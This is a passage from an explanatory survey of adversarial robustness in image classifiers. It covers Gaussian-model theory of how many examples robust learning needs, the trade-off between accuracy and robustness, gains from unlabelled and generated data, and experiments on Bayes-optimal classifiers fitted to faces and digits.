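Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which the gap can disappear. Every coordinate is +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either white or black. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate of a point matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one labelled point is again enough for a clean error of at most 1%.

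Linear classifiers have the same difficulty as before. At the largest budgets the theorem covers, which shrink like d^(−1/4), they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithm. A small nonlinear step solves the problem by first replacing every coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more, and with −1 otherwise. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 can't push it past zero, so this step restores the original point. One example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

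The two models are equally hard to learn when there is no attacker, but they differ greatly in difficulty when there is one. Knowing that a data set is easy to classify therefore doesn't tell us how many examples we need to train a robust classifier. For photographs, we would also need to know which model they resemble.

### Tests on digits, house numbers and photographs

To find out, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on three image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits that are mostly pure black and white, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains the small photographs described earlier. They trained on subsets of increasing size and recorded the best accuracy over several network sizes and training budgets.

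On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the network could fit all its training images even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and differed little between training and test images.

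The comparison of subset sizes is a weak test of the Gaussian model. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so under almost any theory, reaching a given level of robust accuracy will take at least as many images as reaching the same level of clean accuracy. The 50-point gap in robust accuracy between training and test images on CIFAR-10 is better evidence, because it shows that the network had learned robustness only around the training images.

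The binary model led to a riskier prediction, that thresholding the pixels would reduce the number of images needed for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, which blanks out pixel values close to black in one channel and values close to white in another. The network could have learned such filters itself, so the change added prior knowledge but no capacity. The number of images needed fell greatly, and at ε = 0.1 even ordinary training with this layer came close to the best robust accuracies of the time. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference, as expected for images with many intermediate colour values. The CIFAR-10 result rules out the binary model for photographs, but it doesn't establish the Gaussian one.

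### The best robust rule and its cost in accuracy

The clouds so far have had the same noise in every direction. Unequal noise adds a second cause of fragility, which remains even if the learner knows the distribution perfectly.

Let the centres be μ and −μ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes the size and direction of the noise. Bhagoji and colleagues found the best possible robust rule for this case, and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, put it in a simpler form. First find the shift z within the attacker's budget that brings the two clouds closest together, measured in units of noise:

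minimise s² = (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z).

Then use the ordinary best classifier for the shifted clouds, whose weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

Its robust error is Φ(−s), the lowest any classifier can achieve. If the features are independent and the budget is in the ℓ∞ norm, each feature's weight can be calculated separately. A feature with mean μᵢ and spread σᵢ gets a weight of (|μᵢ| − ε)/σᵢ², with the sign of μᵢ, or zero if |μᵢ| is no larger than ε. The most accurate rule instead uses a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ².

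Take two features with means 2 and 0.5, spreads 1 and 0.1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

| Rule | Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | 2 and 50 | 0.000004% | 28.9% |
| Most robust | 1.5 and 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

Under the accurate rule, a point from the plus cloud has an average score of 2 × 2 + 50 × 0.5 = 29, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The attacker can subtract 0.5 × (2 + 50) = 26, which leaves an average of 3. That is 0.56 standard deviations above zero, which gives the 28.9% error rate under attack. Under the robust rule, the average score is 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the attacker can subtract only 0.75.

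The second feature is more reliable when there is no attack. Its mean is five standard deviations from zero, so a classifier trained for accuracy will give it a large weight. But its mean is also small in absolute terms, so the attacker can erase it completely. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that useful but fragile features exist because the attacker's norm doesn't match the shape of the noise. In a photograph, a faint texture that reliably distinguishes two kinds of animal could be such a feature.

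The attack also makes learning slower. Dan and colleagues proved that the extra robust error from having only n examples shrinks roughly as e^(−s²/2) × d/n. In the two-feature example, the attack reduces s from 5.4 to 1.5, which makes the exponential factor more than 600,000 times larger. The result covers any covariance and much noisier data than the earlier theorems, so the difficulty of learning robustly isn't limited to the parameters Schmidt and colleagues chose.

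In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) worked out exactly when the best robust rule sacrifices accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, for classes of equal size. If the features are independent, the most robust rule is also the most accurate only if the means of all features that carry any signal have the same magnitude, and it is at least ε. They consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice.

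They also proved that the loss of clean accuracy is at most on the order of ε² for small budgets. In the two-feature example, their bound applies up to about ε = 0.28. At ε = 0.1, the robust rule has weights of 1.9 and 40, and its clean error is 3.8 in 100 million instead of 3.6. The loss is negligible until the budget is large enough to remove a feature that the classifier needs. At ε = 0.5, the clean error is 2.3%.

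The weights also depend on the attacker's norm. For ℓ2 attacks, Kumano's version of the formula adds the same constant to the variance of every feature, so a low-noise feature loses weight gradually and never drops out. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the weights in the example become 1.80 and 4.14, giving a clean error of 0.1% and a robust error of 3.2%.

Kumano also proved that ordinary training fails to produce a robust transformer even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless the budget is zero or all the directions that carry signal have equal noise. Adversarial training across tasks approaches the best robust error but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In small experiments on pairs of image classes the models hadn't seen, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These experiments agree with the predicted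 trade-off, but they don't test whether the number of examples needed grows like √d.

In the Gaussian model, fragility has two separate causes. Ordinary training gives weight to features that an attacker can erase, and more data won't change that. Adversarial training avoids those features but needs more examples to find good weights for the others.

### Extra images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. The learner first trains on a few labelled points, enough to be right about two thirds of the time. It then uses this rough classifier to label many new points, and averages the new points using those labels. The wrong labels make the average shorter but hardly change its direction, while the noise shrinks as the number of points grows. The number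 of unlabelled points needed is on the same order as with labelled points, though the constant in the proof is 72 times larger.

Irrelevant points make learning from unlabelled data less efficient. If only a share α of the unlabelled points belong to either class and the rest are noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant points, and therefore about 1/α² times as many points in total.

Carmon and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images selected from a much larger collection of small pictures. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, and clean accuracy was 89.7%. TRADES, the form of adversarial training they built on, reached 55.4% under the same attack and had 84.9% clean accuracy. The best earlier method, which started from a robust network trained on a larger labelled data set, reached 57.7% under that attack. These measurements predate AutoAttack,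 so the robust accuracies may be somewhat too high. Ordinary training on the same enlarged data set gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. As in the Gaussian model, the extra data improved robustness only when the training method was designed for it.

SVHN allowed a cleaner test because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled images. Carmon and colleagues removed those labels and still gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy over training on the 73,000 main images alone. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

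These experiments confirm a prediction that could easily have failed, but they aren't evidence for the Gaussian model in particular. Robustness requires a classifier's answer to stay the same near each image, and training for this doesn't require correct labels. Carmon and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for trying unlabelled data, and that reason would apply to almost any distribution.

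Researchers still use the Gaussian result to justify new defences. In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues propose a training method that attacks two altered copies of an image and blends the results. The network is trained to make its prediction for this blend match the blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. To motivate the method, they prove that on the order of √d unlabelled points can close the gap between standard and robust learning in the Gaussian model.

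Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem assumes new, independent points, while in practice the method uses altered copies of the training images. In the Gaussian model, copies made without any outside knowledge of θ can't help in this way, because the lower bound covers every algorithm, including one that begins by copying its data. The method may work for other reasons, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The improvements on CIFAR-10 are also small. With one standard network, robust accuracy is 47.9%, compared with 47.7% for the best of four baseline methods. In a stronger implementation, it is 51.7%, compared with 50.8%.

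### Generated images

The largest gains in robustness since 2019 have come from adding generated images to the data for adversarial training. Researchers train a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and use it to generate millions of new images. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, provide the clearest measurement of how much generated images help. They trained the same network for the same number of steps and varied only the share of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. With real images alone, clean accuracy was 77.2% and robust accuracy 56.9%. These rose to 88.9% and 62.6% with 10% generated images, and to 94.4% and 73.8% with 90%. Generated images alone were almost as good, at 94.4%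 and 73.6%. They measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.

The 17-point gain from data alone is weaker support than it seems for the theory that robustness needs more examples, because the diffusion model that generated the extra data had learned from the same 50,000 photographs. In the Gaussian model, the lower bound would still apply to this procedure, because a learner who fits a generator to n points and then draws a million new ones has only n points' worth of information about θ.

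The success on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that its 50,000 images held much more information about robust classification than earlier training methods had extracted. The improvement probably came from prior knowledge about images built into the diffusion model's design, which is one of the two workarounds that Schmidt and colleagues described. The result weakens the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small, but the dataset may still be too small for a standard network trained in the standard way.

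In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found more evidence for this view. They trained a classifier to match the internal features of a diffusion model, without adding any images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 55.3% to 57.7%, and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%. They also note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this may help explain why generated images are useful. The Gaussian theorems don't cover that possibility, because they treat every example as a fresh draw from the same Gaussians.

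### More data or more compute

The highest published robust accuracies usually come from combining more images with larger networks and longer training. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, all measured with AutoAttack. WRN stands for WideResNet, a convolutional network, and ViT for vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. An epoch is traditionally one pass through the 50,000 training images. The first five rows come from the comparison by Huang and colleagues, and the last from Wu and colleagues.

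| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| 50 million | ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The second and third rows are the only two that differ in a single factor, the length of training. Doubling it on the same million generated images added 0.6 points. The last two rows appear to use the same data and differ only in compute. The larger network takes about 3.3 times as long per training step and ran for five times as many epochs, so the final 3.7 points took about 16 times as much machine time. Wu and colleagues also changed one factor at a time. Changing only to the larger network gave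 72.2%, and only tripling the smaller network's training time gave 72.5%.

On CIFAR-10, more varied data has brought much larger gains than more compute. But the two aren't fully independent. When a network trains for a long time on a small set of real images, its robustness on new images can start to fall while its training loss is still improving. A large supply of images makes long training worthwhile, and generating those images also takes compute.

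The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues treats the question more systematically. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is a floor that neither can lower. Both B and E depend on image quality. With poor images, the best way to use additional compute is mainly to enlarge the network. With good ones, network and data set should grow at roughly the same rate. Each image appeared only once in training, so the formula separates data from network size but can't separate new images from additional training steps.

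Their best model used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach a robust accuracy of 74%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. The slow progress since then is consistent with this estimate. The top result in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, 75.28%, is only 0.3 points above the best result that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025.

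This rise is much slower than in the Gaussian example, where going from one training point to five cut the robust error from 53% to almost nothing. With 300 million generated images instead of 50,000 real ones, a 6,000-fold increase, the classifier still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. Some of those images no longer fit their labels, but human accuracy of about 90% suggests that most of the remaining errors have another cause. Errors caused by the shortage of examples that Schmidt and colleagues describe should largely disappear once there is enough data.

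On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on a large collection of other images. Adding 4 million generated images to adversarial training raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 49.4% to 54.3% for a convolutional network, and from 51.6% to 54.9% for a vision transformer. Generated data still helps with larger photographs, but less than on CIFAR-10.

### When more data hurts

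The same Gaussian model can produce the opposite result. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that more training examples can make an adversarially trained classifier fall further behind an ordinary one on clean data. Yifei Min and colleagues reached a related conclusion the same year.

The effect is easiest to see with a linear loss, which decreases without limit as the score on the correct side rises, and with each weight restricted to between −1 and 1. Ordinary training then sets each weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of its feature's average in the training data. Adversarial training does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

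Consider a feature with a true mean of 0.5, a spread of 1 and a budget of 0.6. An attacker can erase it, so the best robust rule gives it no weight. A learner with few examples doesn't know this, because noise often pushes the measured average above 0.6. Averaged over many possible training sets, the weights are:

| Training points | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
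| 10 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

A larger weight on this feature improves performance on clean data. Ordinary training improves steadily. Adversarial training improves slightly at first and then gets worse, as evidence accumulates that the feature is too weak to survive an attack. The difference between the two columns grows from 0.06 to almost 1.

This concerns clean accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues, which are about robust accuracy. With more data, the adversarially trained classifier approaches the best robust rule, and in the two-feature example that rule has a clean error of 2.3%. The loss of clean accuracy depends on how many useful features are weaker than the perturbation budget.

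Experiments on photographs have so far shown little sign of this effect. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4% as the share of generated images increased to 90%, and it also rises from each row to the next in the CIFAR-10 table. Perhaps most of the features that networks use in photographs are strong enough to withstand perturbations of up to 8/255, or perhaps the data sets are still too small for the decline to begin.

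Huang and colleagues recorded one loss of a different kind from additional data. They trained an ImageNet vision transformer against ℓ∞ attacks, and adding generated images improved its accuracy against those attacks. But its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of length 2, which were not used in its training, fell from 53.3% to 50.8%. The convolutional network's accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the same test.

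## Mixtures fitted to photographs

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built Gaussian mixtures whose samples look like slightly blurred faces and handwritten digits. Because a computer can evaluate the density of these mixtures at any image, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier and attack it. On one version of their data, the optimal classifier withstood small changes, but convolutional networks trained on the same images did not. They concluded that vulnerability is often a failure of training rather than an unavoidable result of high dimension.

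The experiments show that ordinary training can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. They provide less evidence about photographs, because Richardson and Weiss manually set the property that made the optimal classifier robust.

### Fitting a mixture to each class

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) treats the images of one class as points near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. It covers the surface with many nearly flat Gaussian clouds. Each cloud generates an image as

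x = µ + Az + η,

where µ is the cloud's average image, z is a short list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, A is a matrix that turns those numbers into changes across the whole image, and η is independent noise in each pixel. The covariance matrix of the cloud is AAᵀ + D, where D holds the noise variances.

Keeping z short makes the fitting feasible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and Richardson and Weiss used six numbers in z, so each cloud has 784 × 8 = 6,272 parameters. A cloud with an unrestricted covariance matrix would have more than 300,000.

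They split CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by an attribute such as smiling, and fitted a separate MFA to each part with the algorithm from their earlier paper, *On GANs and GMMs* (2018). Each face model had one cloud per thousand photographs and ten numbers in z, and each digit model had 25 clouds. They then drew new training and test images from the fitted models. Because the models are the true source of these images, comparing the two models' densities gives the Bayes-optimal rule. They made 12 face datasets and 3 digit datasets, and the optimal rule was close to 100% accurate on all of them.

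### Equal and unequal spreads

Three theorems describe when the optimal rule is robust. The first applies to the two equal spherical clouds discussed earlier. Their optimal rule is robust in any number of dimensions if their centres are far apart compared with their spread. Richardson and Weiss illustrated this by using two face photographs as the centres, in 49,152 dimensions, and adding noise to make copies of each. Fooling the optimal rule took a large, visible change to the face, but a faint change was enough to fool a convolutional network trained on the noisy copies.

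The second theorem extends this to MFAs whose clouds all have the same pixel noise σ and the same amounts of stretch along their flat directions. As σ shrinks, the optimal rule approaches giving each image the class of the nearest flat cloud. Changing an image by δ can't alter its distance to any flat cloud by more than δ, so if flat clouds of opposite classes are at least D apart, no change shorter than D/2 can alter the answer. The proof also assumes that each image clearly belongs to one cloud within each class and stays with it after the change.

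The third theorem covers the vulnerable case. If one class has almost no spread in some direction while the other spreads out in every direction, almost every point of the narrow class is very close to the boundary.

Two Gaussians on a line show why. Let both have their centre at zero, and let the narrow one have spread s and the wide one spread 1. Their densities are equal at a distance of

t = s √(2 ln(1/s) / (1 − s²))

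from the centre. For s = 0.01, t is 0.03. Inside that distance the narrow class is more probable, and outside it the wide class is. This rule misclassifies only 0.2% of narrow points and 2.4% of wide ones, yet a change of just over 0.03 moves any narrow point across the boundary.

Richardson and Weiss count any change in the classifier's answer as a successful attack. In this example, though, the moved point really is more likely to have come from the wide class. If the points were images, a person would see the same face before and after the move, but the most likely class under the density would change. Whether this is an adversarial example depends on whether the person or the density determines the true label.

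### Attacks on the optimal rule and on trained classifiers

Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their data. For the symmetric version, they replaced every fitted noise variance with the same small value, σ = 0.01. For the asymmetric version, they gave each class one outlier cloud, centred near the average of all images, with much larger noise of 0.5 per pixel.

Their attack on the optimal rule takes small steps along the gradient of the difference in log density until the classification changes. They don't limit the total size of the change, and they report the mean ℓ2 length of the successful attacks. For faces, they found changes averaging less than 1.5 almost impossible to see, while changes averaging around 3 clearly altered the image.

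On the male/female data, the mean change was 0.9 for the asymmetric version and 3.3 for the symmetric one. For the digits 0 and 6, it was 0.5 and 3.0. The theory provides a separate check on the symmetric figures. On the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest flat cloud of the other class was 6.2, and half of that is 3.1, close to the measured 3.3. If the attack had been missing much shorter routes to the boundary, its result would have been well above 3.1.

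They then trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric data: a convolutional network, a linear support vector machine, and a support vector machine with a radial kernel. Training a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap to the training points. This boundary is flat in the linear version, while the radial kernel allows a curved one based on distances to the training points. The table gives the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier.

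| Dataset | Optimal rule | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial-kernel machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

Richardson and Weiss describe the network as vulnerable on all 15 datasets, but the result is much clearer for faces. On the three face datasets in the table, fooling the network took about a quarter of the change needed to fool the optimal rule, compared with 60 to 70% on the two datasets of digits.

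Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did training it on more images, up to a million. The radial-kernel machine trained on the same datasets was much harder to fool, so a lack of information in the images can't explain the network's weakness. However, the machine's clean accuracy on the synthetic faces averaged only 95%, compared with 99.7% for the network.

### Equal spreads by design

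The optimal rule was robust on the symmetric data because Richardson and Weiss gave every cloud the same noise, so the experiment can't show whether photographs of smiling and unsmiling people have equal spreads. The asymmetric version has the same limitation, since the optimal rule's vulnerability there comes from two added clouds of very noisy images.

This choice can greatly change the distance to the boundary. When two narrow Gaussians on a line have different centres, the boundary divides the distance between the centres roughly in proportion to the spreads. If the spreads are equal, the boundary is halfway. If one spread is ten times the other, the boundary is about one eleventh of the way from the narrower class's centre to the other. For centres 6.2 apart, that puts it about 0.56 from the narrower class's centre instead of 3.1. At 0.56, it is closer than the network's boundary on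 any of the three face datasets in the table.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Latent Models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) also fitted MFAs to MNIST and found extremely small noise variances. Small variances don't settle the question, because the result depends on the ratio between the spreads, not their size. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real data may contain such asymmetries. A more informative test would attack the optimal rule for the fitted mixtures before either adjustment.

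The finding about the network holds despite this objection. Regardless of how the symmetric data came about, a robust and accurate classifier existed for them, and training didn't produce it.

### Blurred faces that are easy to classify

*On GANs and GMMs* reports that MFA samples are less sharp than those of generative adversarial networks (GANs) but cover the full range of images better. Blur removes fine texture, which may contain the useful but fragile features of photographs described in the previous section. The network was vulnerable even without this texture. But the optimal rule's robustness on blurred faces doesn't show how robust the optimal rule for sharp faces would be.

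Richardson and Weiss checked how closely the synthetic faces resembled real ones by training networks on the symmetric synthetic data and testing them on photographs. Averaged over five attributes, their accuracy was five percentage points lower than that of networks trained on photographs. For smiling, it was 85.6%, compared with 89.5%. The synthetic images evidently kept most of the information a network needs to recognise a smile.

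The synthetic images were also much easier to classify. A network could reach 100% accuracy on synthetic smiles but less than 90% on real ones. At least part of this gap comes from how the synthetic images were constructed. Flat ten-dimensional clouds almost never intersect in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the two classes separate almost perfectly when the noise is tiny. Real photographs, however, include half-smiles that people might label either way.

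### Whether the attack was too weak for the radial-kernel machine

The radial-kernel machine is important to the argument because it shows that an algorithm could learn a robust classifier from the same images. Its score for an image x is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training images, the yᵢ are their labels, and training sets the αᵢ and b. When γ is large, each training image affects only its immediate surroundings, and the score is almost flat everywhere else. An attack that follows the slope can get stuck there.

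Han and Rubinstein (2017) demonstrated this on a two-dimensional example in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*. Raising γ from 100 to 10,000 left test accuracy at 100%, but attacks that had reached the boundary took far more steps or moved away from it. Richardson and Weiss used the highest γ that still gave high accuracy, where this problem is most likely.

Their results show signs of it. An attack with no limit on length should always succeed, because it could turn any image into one from the other class. But the radial-kernel machine still had an accuracy of 4 to 26% after the attack, compared with 0 to 2% for the other classifiers. Some of that accuracy apparently comes from images that the machine misclassified before the attack and classified correctly after it. Subtracting those leaves 2 to 22% of images on which the attack seems to have failed.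 The reported means leave out these failures, and some of the successful attacks may have made longer changes than necessary. Richardson and Weiss repeated part of the experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful change, and got similar lengths, but that attack also follows slopes.

Other studies suggest that much of the machine's robustness is real. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) used formal verification, which proves, without relying on an attack, that no permitted change to an image alters the answer. They proved robustness for a high share of MNIST test images, especially compared with similar results for neural networks. The kernels they tested included radial ones.

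The most recent evidence comes from Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They chose each model's settings by its clean accuracy, so they didn't deliberately favour large values of γ. They attacked the models with AutoAttack and a method that uses only the model's outputs. Kernel machines were consistently more robust than networks without adversarial training, in some cases by 40 percentage points on tasks with many classes and 70 points on tasks with two, at nearly the same clean accuracy. They note that Gaussian kernels, the kind in the formula above, need proper tuning to be robust. The figure of 2.23 for smiling is best read as an upper limit on the average distance to the machine's boundary from the images on which the attack succeeded.

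### Real photographs

Richardson and Weiss also trained the three kinds of classifier to recognize five attributes in real CelebA photographs and to distinguish ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Again, small changes fooled the networks and the linear machines, while the radial-kernel machines were much harder to fool.

Here, though, nobody knows the optimal rule, so the comparison can't show that training causes the network's vulnerability. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the radial-kernel machine's clean accuracy was on average 7% lower than the network's. Its robustness may reflect a trade-off with accuracy that might also apply to the best classifier for photographs. Low accuracy alone doesn't produce robustness, since the linear machine was the least accurate and the easiest to fool.

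### Why more images did not help

The lack of any significant gain from a million images doesn't contradict the sample-size theorems of Schmidt and colleagues.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) distinguishes several possible reasons for vulnerability: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, or the data are sufficient but the computation is infeasible. The theorems of Richardson and Weiss address only the first possibility, because they assume the densities are known. Schmidt and colleagues address the second, using a model in which a robust classifier exists.

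The two models also differ in the attacker's norm and in how far apart the classes are. Schmidt and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget and allow the noise in each coordinate to grow with the dimension. Richardson and Weiss use ℓ2 changes and very small noise. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, with a signal of about 1 per coordinate, robustness requires roughly ε²σ² examples. This is far less than one when σ is close to zero, so the sample-size theory predicts no shortage of data for two tight, well-separated clouds.

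The million-image experiment also used ordinary training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Carmon and colleagues, extra images did not make ordinarily trained networks more robust either. Richardson and Weiss also tried adversarial training, using TRADES at several strengths. Only one setting produced a robust network, and its accuracy was well below that of the optimal rule and the radial-kernel machine. This is stronger evidence against current training methods, because on these data a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Repeating the test with increasing numbers of images would show whether a shortage of data caused the lower accuracy.

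### How training can miss a robust classifier

Two later papers prove that training can fail in this way on simpler data. Both use k Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, assign several clouds to each class, and study networks with one hidden layer. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, produces networks that classify new points well but are much less robust than the best available network. The proof covers any training set above a modest minimum size, so more data doesn't solve the problem in this setting.

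In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked out what such a network learns when the clouds' centres all have length √d and are at right angles to one another. Gradient descent makes every hidden unit respond to the sum of all the centres in one class. A robust network would instead recognise each cloud separately.

An attacker can exploit that sum by subtracting a small fraction c of every centre in the point's own class and adding the same fraction of every centre in the other. If the two classes have equal numbers of clouds, the score for the correct class falls from d to d(1 − ck/2), while the score for the other class rises from about zero to dck/2. The scores are equal when c = 1/k, which requires a total change of length √(d/k). With 3,072 dimensions and 10 clouds, this length is 17.5, whereas half the distance between two centres is 39.2. With more clouds, the attack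 needs an even smaller change.

The proof requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which is far beyond the size of ordinary images. But Li and colleagues saw the same averaging in simulations with d = 3,072 and k = 10.

They also proved that gradient descent finds a robust network when each cloud has its own label. To test this on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Networks trained on the original ten labels were more robust at telling the two groups apart than networks trained on the two group labels. Finer labels help only partly, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers train on all ten labels and are still easy to fool.

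### Low-dimensional structure and the cost of robustness

Javanmard and Mehrabi asked whether classifiers must give up accuracy to become robust when the data have few underlying dimensions. In their main Gaussian model, a point starts as k Gaussian numbers z with mean µ or −µ, depending on its class. A matrix W then spreads these numbers over d pixels. (They also allow a further nonlinear step.) They proved that the gap between the robust and clean errors of the Bayes-optimal rule disappears as d grows, provided that

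ε d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0,

where ε is the budget in the ℓp norm, for p of at least 2, and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction of z.

Suppose that W stretches every direction equally and gives each pixel a fixed amount of signal. The stretch is then √(d/k), and the optimal rule's robust error under an ℓ2 budget is Φ(ε√(k/d) − ‖µ‖). With ‖µ‖ = 1 and ε = 1:

| Pixels per underlying dimension (d/k) | Clean error | Robust error |
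| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 25 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 100 | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The gap shrinks because adding pixels moves the classes further apart while the attacker's budget stays the same. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can also change the new pixels, so the gap shrinks only if the budget is also small compared with 1/√k.

This result is about the optimal rule, which ignores changes that leave the k-dimensional surface, but trained classifiers may not ignore them. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) argues that as the difference between the two dimensions grows, smaller changes away from the surface can fool an ordinarily trained model. Both results can hold, because training data on the surface don't constrain how a network behaves elsewhere. Javanmard and Mehrabi also proved that, for a linear version of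 their model, adversarial training closes the gap even when the surface is unknown.

The test on images used mixtures of factor analyzers (MFAs) fitted to the MNIST digits 0 and 6, with ten clouds per class and one, ten or a hundred underlying dimensions per cloud. For each number of dimensions, the attack on one generated image was strengthened until the optimal rule failed. The rule failed at an ℓ2 budget of 22.6 with one dimension, 11 with ten, and 7 with a hundred.

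The order agrees with the theory, but the distances are far too large to be credible measures of robustness. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so no two images can be more than √784 = 28 apart. Richardson and Weiss needed an average change of only 2.98 for the same two digits. Their mixtures were somewhat different, but the difference in attacks probably matters more. They attacked the optimal rule directly, whereas Javanmard and Mehrabi designed their attacks against a separate neural network and then tried them on the optimal rule. Transferred attacks can easily miss the shortest route to the boundary. The same problem affects Javanmard and Mehrabi's larger test on 1,000 images, where the gap between robust and clean error fell towards zero at a budget of 12.

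### Other image data with known densities

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, generated images with normalizing flows, which are networks that turn Gaussian points into images by a reversible transformation. This transformation doesn't change the lowest possible clean error, so they could calculate that error from the Gaussian clouds. They could also make a dataset harder by increasing the clouds' spread. Modern networks came close to this minimum on easy synthetic versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a collection of clothing images), but had much higher error than the minimum on harder versions.

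The lowest possible error can be calculated exactly for the generated images, but the result may be wrong for the photographs they imitate. For CIFAR-10, the calculation gave 2.46%, although an existing classifier had an error of only 0.3% on the real test set. The method also doesn't work for robust error. Attacks are defined by how much they change an image, and a reversible transformation can turn a small change in an image into a large change among the Gaussian points.

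*SynBench* (2022) gives up realistic images and goes back to plain Gaussian classes, because the best robust rule for them has a formula. It feeds the Gaussian data into networks already trained on images and measures how much of the original robustness their internal representations preserve.

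## The case that results on Gaussian data mislead

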